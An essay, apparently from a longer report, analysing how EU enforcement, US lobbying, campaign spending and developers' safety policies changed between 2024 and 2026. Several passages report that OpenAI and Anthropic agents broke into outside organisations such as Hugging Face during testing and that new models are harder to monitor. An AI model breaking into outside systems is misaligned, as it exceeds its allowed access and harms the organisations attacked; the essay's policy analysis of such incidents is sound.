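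OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October, the Commission convened its panel of independent scientists for a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. In November, it asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

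In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and reports that it was still assessing the answers. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had announced no fine or recall under the general-purpose rules. It was much slower than the Commerce Department, whose letter to Anthropic took two models offline within hours, but its pace is fairly normal for an authority that has to defend its decisions in court.

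The small size of the AI Office gives developers a better reason to doubt the threat of enforcement than the postponement does. The office had over 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, or roughly one for each of the more than 30 providers it has to question.

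A small office depends heavily on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to 高. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing use and test results.

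The other reason is that the Act exempts research, and the summer's incidents happened while companies were testing models. The Commission told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risk applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as failures of the risk assessment that developers must carry out even during internal research.

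Even a recall might accomplish little after a testing incident. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or has moved on to another model. He would rather the regulator specify safeguards for future tests, perhaps cutting models off from the internet until the company has solved its safety problems.

Little of this suggests that the postponement weakened the threat to frontier developers. Their main duties kept the same content and dates, and the chance of a fine under the general-purpose rules rose above zero in August 2026. The postponement could have harmed credibility if developers took it as a sign that the Commission would not use its new powers. But since then they have received formal requests and follow-up questions and face the prospect of an investigation, which are better evidence of the Commission's intentions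 than a delay to the rules for hiring software.

How much the expected constraint has risen depends largely on how the dispute over testing is resolved. If the testing exemption covers everything a company does before release, a developer has good reason to make its products safer for the EU market but much less reason to contain the models it is still testing. It could even reduce its legal exposure by keeping a risky model inside the company. A formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic would force the Commission to commit to one reading of the exemption, and if fined, the company could challenge that reading in the EU's courts.

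## What developers said, spent and disclosed, and what forecasters expected

In March 2025, more than five months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI was still asking the federal government to protect it from similar laws. The White House had invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received more than 8,700, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. The deadline fell about two months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, so developers wrote their comments soon after California and the federal government had both retreated from binding rules.

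### What developers asked the White House for

In OpenAI's comments, its vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year and offered the government a trade. Companies would voluntarily work with the Commerce Department on testing their models and keep it informed about risks. In return, they would get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047 as his example.

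OpenAI probably would not have mentioned SB 1047 if it had been convinced that the veto had ended the matter. But the bill's name was also convenient shorthand for any strict state law, and OpenAI was writing to officials who disliked regulation, so it benefited from making the states sound threatening. Comments like these also take almost no effort to write.

Some details are harder to dismiss as salesmanship. Lehane conceded in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, which made his request harder for the White House to grant. So OpenAI understood, nine months before Trump's December order, that an executive order could not remove a state law. Lehane also proposed keeping the three-tier structure of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, on looser terms, so OpenAI apparently did not assume that all of Biden's AI policies would be revoked as Executive Order 14110 had been.

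OpenAI's offer to trade testing for preemption resembles the voluntary agreements in Segerson and Miceli's model, except that the threat came from the states and the federal government was supposed to remove it. The Commerce Department got its testing, but Congress never passed preemption. Either OpenAI valued the testing for other reasons, or it saw no point in withdrawing from it while a federal deal was still possible.

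Google also asked for preemption. Anthropic, which had submitted its comments a week before OpenAI, instead prioritized government oversight of testing models for national security risks and tighter export controls on chips, according to Jones (2025) in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. In its own summary, Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. A developer with that forecast should care a great deal about when a rule takes effect, because a strict law that starts in 2028 would miss the period the developer worries about most.

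Anthropic gave much the same reason for backing a state law. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred federal rules but that AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". The Senate had removed the moratorium two months earlier, so a company choosing where to put its political effort had a pending bill in California and nothing comparable in Congress.

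| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support |
| Comments to the White House (March 2025) | Voluntary testing in return for relief from state laws | Government testing and tighter chip controls |
| SB 53 (2025) | Opposed it | Endorsed it |
| 2026 | Asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 | Promoted its own federal bill in October |

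Anthropic publicly opposed only the version of SB 1047 before its amendments, although Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that it opposed the bill.

The two companies could have disagreed about SB 53 even if they had thought it equally likely to pass. A developer that already publishes what a law requires has little to lose from it, while its rivals may have more. OpenAI's change of position is more informative than either company's position at any one time. OpenAI changed its position in the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and when stricter rules looked more likely than they had for years. Supporting a moderate change to SB 53 is sensible for a company that fears stricter rules, though OpenAI may also have learned from the incident that the law had a gap.

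### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog group POGO. POGO puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. Their average monthly spending rose from less than $0.8 million in 2024 and 2025 to about $2 million in 2026.

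Lobbying therefore grew fastest after the veto, the revocation and the December order, all of which should have made developers less worried about regulation. This suggests that the companies had not ruled out being regulated.

However, only some of the larger companies sharply increased their lobbying spending. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, while Google stayed at about $6.5 million and Microsoft at about $5 million. A general rise in the fear of regulation should have increased spending at all four. Lobbyists told the Financial Times that the industry faced more political fights and was building a permanent presence in Washington. The second explanation fits the figures better,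 because OpenAI and Anthropic were young companies catching up with firms that had employed lobbyists for decades.

These reports also cover only federal lobbying, so they leave out whatever companies spent in Sacramento on SB 53 or in Albany on the RAISE Act. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company. But Meta also lobbies on matters that have little to do with frontier models.

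### Campaign money

The larger sums went into elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to figures cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Nearly all of the money came from two networks with opposing goals.

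| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, $40 million to an associated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spent on the Bores primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

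Leading the Future started with around $100 million in August 2025, weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium. The timing suggests that its donors were reacting to the defeat of preemption, which meant they could expect more constraint from the states. But they were also copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Fairshake had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward those who didn't.

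Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 and became the main target. By Sledge's count, the two networks put $21.3 million into his Democratic primary, 42% of everything they spent on primaries that year. Hochul had signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, three months before the vote, so the spending could not have stopped it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Punishing Bores made sense only if the donors expected other legislators to write similar bills and thought the spending would deter some of them.

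This reverses the roles in the reputation model of Dal Bó and colleagues. The industry is now the long-lived player that makes threats, and the legislators are the targets who come and go. But the threat may have been weak, because Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores said afterwards that the spending had raised the issue's profile.

Leading the Future became more cautious in the autumn. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent the most in a competitive race, $4.8 million, on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. It finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

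### What the spending implies

The donors' spending on Leading the Future shows that they still thought strict rules were possible, since people don't normally pay to stop something they think will never happen, but it doesn't show that they thought such rules were likely. If they expected $100 million to reduce the chance of strict rules by five percentage points, they need only have believed that the chance was at least 5% to begin with.

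Federal lobbying is even weaker evidence, because the amounts are so small relative to the companies' income. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million on federal lobbying that quarter, less than 0.05% of Anthropic's revenue. A very slight concern about regulation, or one good government contract, could justify a company's share.

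A fall in spending is just as hard to interpret. When Leading the Future avoided contested races, its donors may have been as worried about regulation as before. Public opinion had turned against data centres and AI, so adverts from the AI industry may have stopped helping the candidates they supported, and might well have hurt them.

The source of the money also matters. OpenAI's president and his wife gave to Leading the Future, but the company did not, and a venture capital firm has investments in many AI companies that no frontier law covers. Some donors are hard to identify. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that the group moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog alleges this breaks the disclosure rules.

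Anthropic, by contrast, spent money to get a rule. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that the company made two gifts to Public First Action, the second of $20 million in late July. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts on elections, though a restricted gift can still free up other money for campaigning. Anthropic and the donors on the other side presumably gave because they thought the outcome was undecided.

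In the Bores primary, the network that wanted more safeguards outspent its rival by almost two to one. That spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser's statement to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Steinhauser runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety.

Critics doubt that Anthropic's support for regulation shows it is willing to accept a burden. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". If he is right, a developer could, for example, expect a law to cost it $50 million in compliance but bring in $200 million in extra business, and it would spend money supporting the law even if it didn't care about safety. The gifts would still be evidence that Anthropic took the prospect of regulation seriously, but not that it expected regulation to hurt its business.

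### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's 2012 prospectus.

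The length of a disclosure is a bad measure of how much a company worries about regulation. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that faces no frontier AI law, wrote 50,400 words. The content is more useful, and Lansing quotes the passages on regulation extensively.

Anthropic tells investors that its political activity could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It also says that policymakers may not adopt the rules it has been asking for, and that if they do, the rules would apply to Anthropic and could delay its models and slow its growth. The company gives no probabilities for these outcomes.

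Anthropic warns that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny of it, or stricter requirements, than less transparent competitors face, and could do so again. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model of early restraint, a company that restrains itself reduces the pressure for a law. In Anthropic's account, openness increases the pressure because published failures give regulators something to act on. If Anthropic believes this, it does not expect its disclosures to avert regulation, and may instead publish them to reassure customers or to encourage a law that binds everyone.

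Most of the political risks Nolan lists from the prospectus involve officials' discretion rather than statutes. They include possible nationalization and the dispute with the Pentagon, which began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns that the dispute could damage its reputation however it ends. The company has learned that the federal government can hurt it without any AI law, and none of the four reversals removed that danger.

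A single prospectus can't show how expectations changed, because there is no earlier one to compare it with. Anthropic had not yet filed anything when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or when Trump revoked Biden's order. OpenAI submitted its prospectus confidentially in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), so the public could not read its risk section then.

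### Support for slowing down

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers publicly supported slowing AI development. At face value, this looks like a request for a much heavier constraint than anything in SB 1047.

The prospectus shows how conditional Anthropic's version was. The company says it has advocated industry-wide standards, mainly on using AI to speed up AI development, so that capabilities don't outrun safety work. It has proposed setting them with the government and other developers. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also points out that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, which the standards would restrain, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

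A developer can sincerely support a rule that slows everyone down while making no effort to slow down alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down alone would cost it $5 billion in business lost to rivals and reduce the danger by an amount it values at $0.5 billion. If everyone slowed down, the cost to it would be $1 billion and the benefit $2 billion.

An insincere developer could say the same thing. If it thinks a mandatory slowdown has a 1% chance, supporting one improves its reputation at almost no risk. Trump still opposed federal legislation when developers made the September statements, so they could safely ask for a slowdown. The statements are therefore weak evidence that developers expected one. If anything, they suggest the opposite, because a company that expected a binding slowdown soon would probably have argued about the terms.

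Anthropic began to argue about the terms of regulation in October. Lansing relays a Politico report that the company was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing found the threshold startling, but SB 53 uses the same number to define a catastrophic risk. Writing a bill commits a developer to wording that its opponents can examine, so a bill is a more credible signal than a statement. The bill also suggests that Anthropic expected Congress to act soon enough for the wording to matter. Anthropic may have wanted a law, or it may have wanted a milder one than Congress would write without help, since the bill as described covers only the most extreme cases.

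The developers also lobbied on antitrust in the third quarter, according to Gold. Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so a company that wanted a joint slowdown would need the government's permission. Lobbying for that permission is better evidence of a sincere wish to slow down than a speech is, but the permission would also help companies that wanted to cooperate for less admirable reasons.

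### Forecasts

People outside the companies have a mixed record of predicting AI rules, as Orrick's and Mowshowitz's forecasts after the SB 1047 veto showed. In September 2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but that the path might not be quick.

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets can quantify such judgments, but what a change in a forecast means depends on the question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that forecasters gave SB 1047 a 50% chance of becoming law and gave California a 65% chance of having some law on frontier models by the end of 2025. The veto would have cut the first forecast to almost zero and perhaps the second to 45%. The first forecast alone would exaggerate the damage to the threat of regulation, because California could still pass a different frontier law and did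 so within a year of the veto.

Odds on preemption are even easier to misread. Higher odds meant less expected constraint on developers when the proposal was only a moratorium, but not necessarily after the June 2026 draft added federal duties.

A forecasting platform could capture strictness by asking whether a law would require outside audits or allow fines above $10 million. Those forecasts would track expected constraint much more closely than forecasts of whether a particular bill passes.

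### Share prices

Share prices should reflect a rule's strictness, dates and enforcement together, because investors care about the total cost. Economists measure such effects with event studies, which compare how a company's shares moved around an announcement with how they would normally have moved given the overall market. If investors thought the veto had spared Google a large expense, Alphabet's shares should have risen a little more than usual.

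The veto should have had very little effect on share prices, even if investors cared about it. The largest fine that SB 1047 allowed for a model trained with $1 billion of computing was $300 million. Alphabet was worth about $2 trillion at the time, so even a certain saving of $300 million should have raised its shares by only about 0.015%, and they often move by more than 1% on an ordinary day. An event study that found no reaction therefore couldn't distinguish investors who thought the veto very important from investors who had never heard of the bill.

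The timing of the two decisions also makes their effect on share prices hard to measure. Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday, and Trump revoked Biden's order on a public holiday when US markets were closed. On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which set off a sharp fall in American technology shares a week later. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose value depends far more on frontier models than Alphabet's does, had no publicly traded shares on either date.

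Prediction markets had partly filled that gap by October 2026. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on the news of its disappointing third-quarter revenue. Market prices could also reflect the effect of a law that lets the government block a release. That effect could be large enough to see for a company whose income depends on releasing new models every few months.

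## Changes in developers' safety policies and commitments

A regulatory threat is supposed to change how developers build and release models, while lobbying and share filings give some indication only of what developers expect from governments. If the four reversals weakened the threat, voluntary restraint should have fallen after September 2024. Testing this would require the same measure of restraint from before and after the reversals. The closest available evidence is a study of promises that developers made to the Biden White House.

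### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies signed over the following year. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly what their models could and couldn't do. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but took no action on the commitments.

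*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17% across its three indicators, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

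These scores can't show whether restraint fell. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, three months after the veto of SB 1047 and three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order. Repeating the study today wouldn't help much, because they counted anything a company had published since the start of 2023. A company that gave up testing in 2025 would keep its points for testing in 2023. A useful repeat would count only what each company had published about its newest models.

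The scores also measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing about it, since a description of its defences could help a thief. The study is still a useful baseline. Before three of the four reversals, companies were already documenting only about half of what they had promised, so poor compliance in 2026 would not by itself be evidence that anything had got worse.

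### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The clearest case of a developer withdrawing a promise involves Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework the company published in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level and the company could not put the required safeguards in place.

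A pause would be among the most expensive forms of voluntary restraint, but Anthropic never had to pause under this rule. In May 2025 it activated the third level of safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost. These were mainly filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and tighter security for model weights.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates the safeguards that it will maintain whatever its rivals do, including those it activated in May 2025, from measures that it thinks the whole industry would need to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Security strong enough to stop a government's hackers from stealing a model has moved to the second group, so Anthropic recommends it but no longer promises it.

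Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which it grades its own progress, and Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. The company also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works better than its own and costs about the same.

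Williams and Freund point out that the revision reversed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did less. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might lead to the same safeguards, but under the old rule Anthropic would have had to explain publicly why it was doing less.

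Anthropic removed a threshold from its safety policy when its models appeared close to reaching it. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy changes on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped it and kept only the next threshold up, an AI that fits two years of past progress into one year.

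### Anthropic's three reasons and Karnofsky's account

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision: tests had turned out not to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, there was "an anti-regulatory political climate", and one company could hardly meet the requirements at the highest levels alone. On the last point, it cited the research organization RAND, which had judged the strongest security standard for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

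In its second reason, Anthropic says more directly than any other frontier developer that politics led it to promise less. It wrote that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level. Anthropic didn't name a particular reversal, but its description fits the revocation and the preemption bids better than the veto or the EU's postponement.

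The three reasons are connected. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models became very dangerous, governments would see the danger and help impose safeguards on everyone. That help never came, which is the main reason the highest requirements are hard to meet alone, so the political climate helps explain the third reason too. The unclear tests may in turn have contributed to the political climate. Anthropic's newer models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but a trial in a real laboratory hasn't shown that it is high. This evidence makes a weak case to bring to a legislature, and would have done so even if Newsom had signed SB 1047.

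SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic complained of an anti-regulatory climate. The company counts SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice as successes for its policy, because they make other developers publish frameworks too. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act let each company choose its own safeguards, so they don't protect a developer that pauses against rivals that carry on. SB 1047 would have provided some of that protection by banning dangerous releases. Its veto may therefore have contributed to Anthropic's decision seventeen months later, although Anthropic didn't mention it.

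Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, says instead that its main aim was to repair design flaws. He doesn't dispute that sufficient regulation looked unlikely, but he says this had been clear for some time by 2026. One flaw, according to Williams and Freund, was that Anthropic's staff were under pressure to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could have forced the company to pause.

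Karnofsky's account still leaves room for a political cause, but an earlier one. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, less than five months after the veto and a month after the revocation. If those two reversals had persuaded people at Anthropic that no government would bind their rivals, they would have believed this long before 2026. However, Karnofsky joined the company full-time only in January 2025, with this policy as his main task, which explains the date just as well. He also thinks that a commitment to pause unilaterally was never a good idea, so he would probably have wanted to drop it whatever governments did.

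Both accounts come from parties with an interest in how the revision is explained. A company looks better blaming politics than admitting that a pause would cost too much, and the person who designed a revision has reason to present it as an improvement. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky has said which of the reasons would have been enough on its own.

### How a weaker threat can end a conditional promise

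In the models discussed earlier, a company restrains itself to prepare for a law or to avert one. Anthropic's commitment to pause made the most sense for a different reason, the hope that a law would bind its rivals by the time a pause was required.

The invented developer from the previous section would lose $4.5 billion by slowing down alone and gain $1 billion if everyone slowed down. An unbreakable promise to slow down is worth making only if the developer sees at least an 82% chance that governments will have bound its rivals by the time it must act. If the promise has an escape clause, and backing out would cost $0.2 billion in embarrassment, a chance of about 17% is enough. At a 30% chance, this weaker promise is worth $0.16 billion to the developer. At 10%, its value is negative, and the developer does better to withdraw it before a model triggers it.

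A regulatory reversal could end a promise like Anthropic's even if everyone at the company cared about safety as much as before. Lyon and Maxwell's result that a weaker threat can produce more restraint doesn't apply here, because the developer wants the law rather than trying to avert it. Its promise loses value as the law becomes less likely.

### The charge of a broken promise

Some people concluded from version 3.0 of the policy that Anthropic's commitments could not be trusted. Anthropic had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards, and many readers thought this was binding.

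According to Williams and Freund, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy already let the company loosen its rules, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception considerably. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also argue for regulation to the US government.

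Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 15 October 2024, sixteen days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Despite the timing, the veto probably didn't prompt the revision. Anthropic presented it as the result of a year's experience with the policy, and the company is unlikely to have rewritten the document in two weeks. The clause also treated government action as the remedy, which would be odd if the veto had just convinced Anthropic that no such action was coming.

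In the narrow sense, Anthropic didn't break its word, because it had reserved the right to change the policy and had not yet reached the point where it would have had to pause. The complaint is stronger when it concerns the impression the company gave. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for people thinking the commitment was firmer than it was. If any legislator saw less need for a law because Anthropic had promised to pause, the company benefited from a promise it didn't consider binding. There is no evidence that this happened, though, and Anthropic was supporting SB 53 by September 2025.

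Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to think it was, on balance, better than keeping a commitment that Anthropic wouldn't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If most observers shared that doubt, dropping the commitment removed less restraint than the text suggests. They remained worried that Anthropic still evaluates its own work, and that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

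Anthropic has tightened the policy slightly since. In April 2026, version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal, a better in-house method for finding ways around its weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic has therefore carried out at least part of the Roadmap, but meeting one non-binding goal doesn't show that such goals can replace a commitment to pause.

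### OpenAI's clause on rivals and the missing reports

OpenAI had given itself a way to loosen its commitments ten months before Anthropic's revision. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April 2025, announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The policy itself, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows this only if OpenAI confirms that the rival has released such a system, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

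In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that models manipulate people on a large scale, and reduced self-replication from a tracked danger to a research topic. Both were among the four dangers for which Biden's order had made companies report tests, and OpenAI downgraded them within three months of the order's revocation. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the changes on persuasion and on rivals.

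OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is what one would expect if the order had been supporting parts of its policy, but the company kept tracking biological weapons and hacking, the other two dangers in the order, which had lost the same federal backing. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gave four reasons for the revision, including the growing number of companies building frontier models, and didn't mention regulation in any of them.

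In 2025, safety reports on new models also started to arrive late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a report, then published a short one the following month. All three releases came after the veto and the revocation, and the first two came before California revived its frontier bill. They are probably the best evidence that developers showed less restraint while the threat of regulation was weak.

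The law has since closed much of that gap. SB 53 requires a report with each new frontier model, so a delay like Google's would now probably be illegal. Anthropic and OpenAI also each publish a framework to meet their legal duties, separate from their voluntary one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and the EU, says that the voluntary policy still covers practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's announcement of the legal framework listed "harmful manipulation" among the risks covered, which is close to the risk that OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary policy.

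| Date | Developer | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Wider escape clause; tests at least every six months instead of three | Less restraint |
| March–July 2025 | Google, OpenAI, xAI | Late or missing safety reports | Less |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Clause on rivals; persuasion no longer tracked | Less |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Third level of safeguards activated; security standard narrowed to leave out sophisticated insiders | Mixed |
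| From January 2026 | Large developers | Frameworks and reports required by SB 53 | More disclosure |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Commitment to pause dropped; Risk Reports and Roadmap added | Weaker promise, more disclosure |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Training paused; costly new monitoring | More restraint |
| September 2026 | Six companies | White House accord on controls and outside audits | More, if they carry it out |
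| November 2026 | Anthropic | New model delayed; staff moved to safety work | More |

### More restraint after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI became much more restrained in August 2026, when no federal frontier law was close to passing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says this was because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach Critical, the top level for hacking in OpenAI's framework.

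Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold, and required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable models. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. If the affected training for one model cost $100 million, the monitoring would add $20 million, twenty times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53. Fear of those fines can't explain spending that much. OpenAI may have worried more about the federal government, since the Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models offline in June without any new law.

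The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified good enough safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level and described the safeguards it would need. Six months after Anthropic gave up a similar commitment to pause, OpenAI had actually paused. The break-in makes it hard to know how much OpenAI's commitment contributed to the pause. By then, OpenAI had also decided to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

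Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

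Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November, but accounts differ on what it delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a later public release and limits on employees' use of the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that Anthropic pushed back the model's training by at least six weeks. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security, and it will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one.

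The delay shows that a developer can pause without having promised to. It also goes a little further than Anthropic's prospectus suggested a month earlier, when the company seemed unwilling to slow down alone. But six weeks is short, and the cost is unclear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do much harm.

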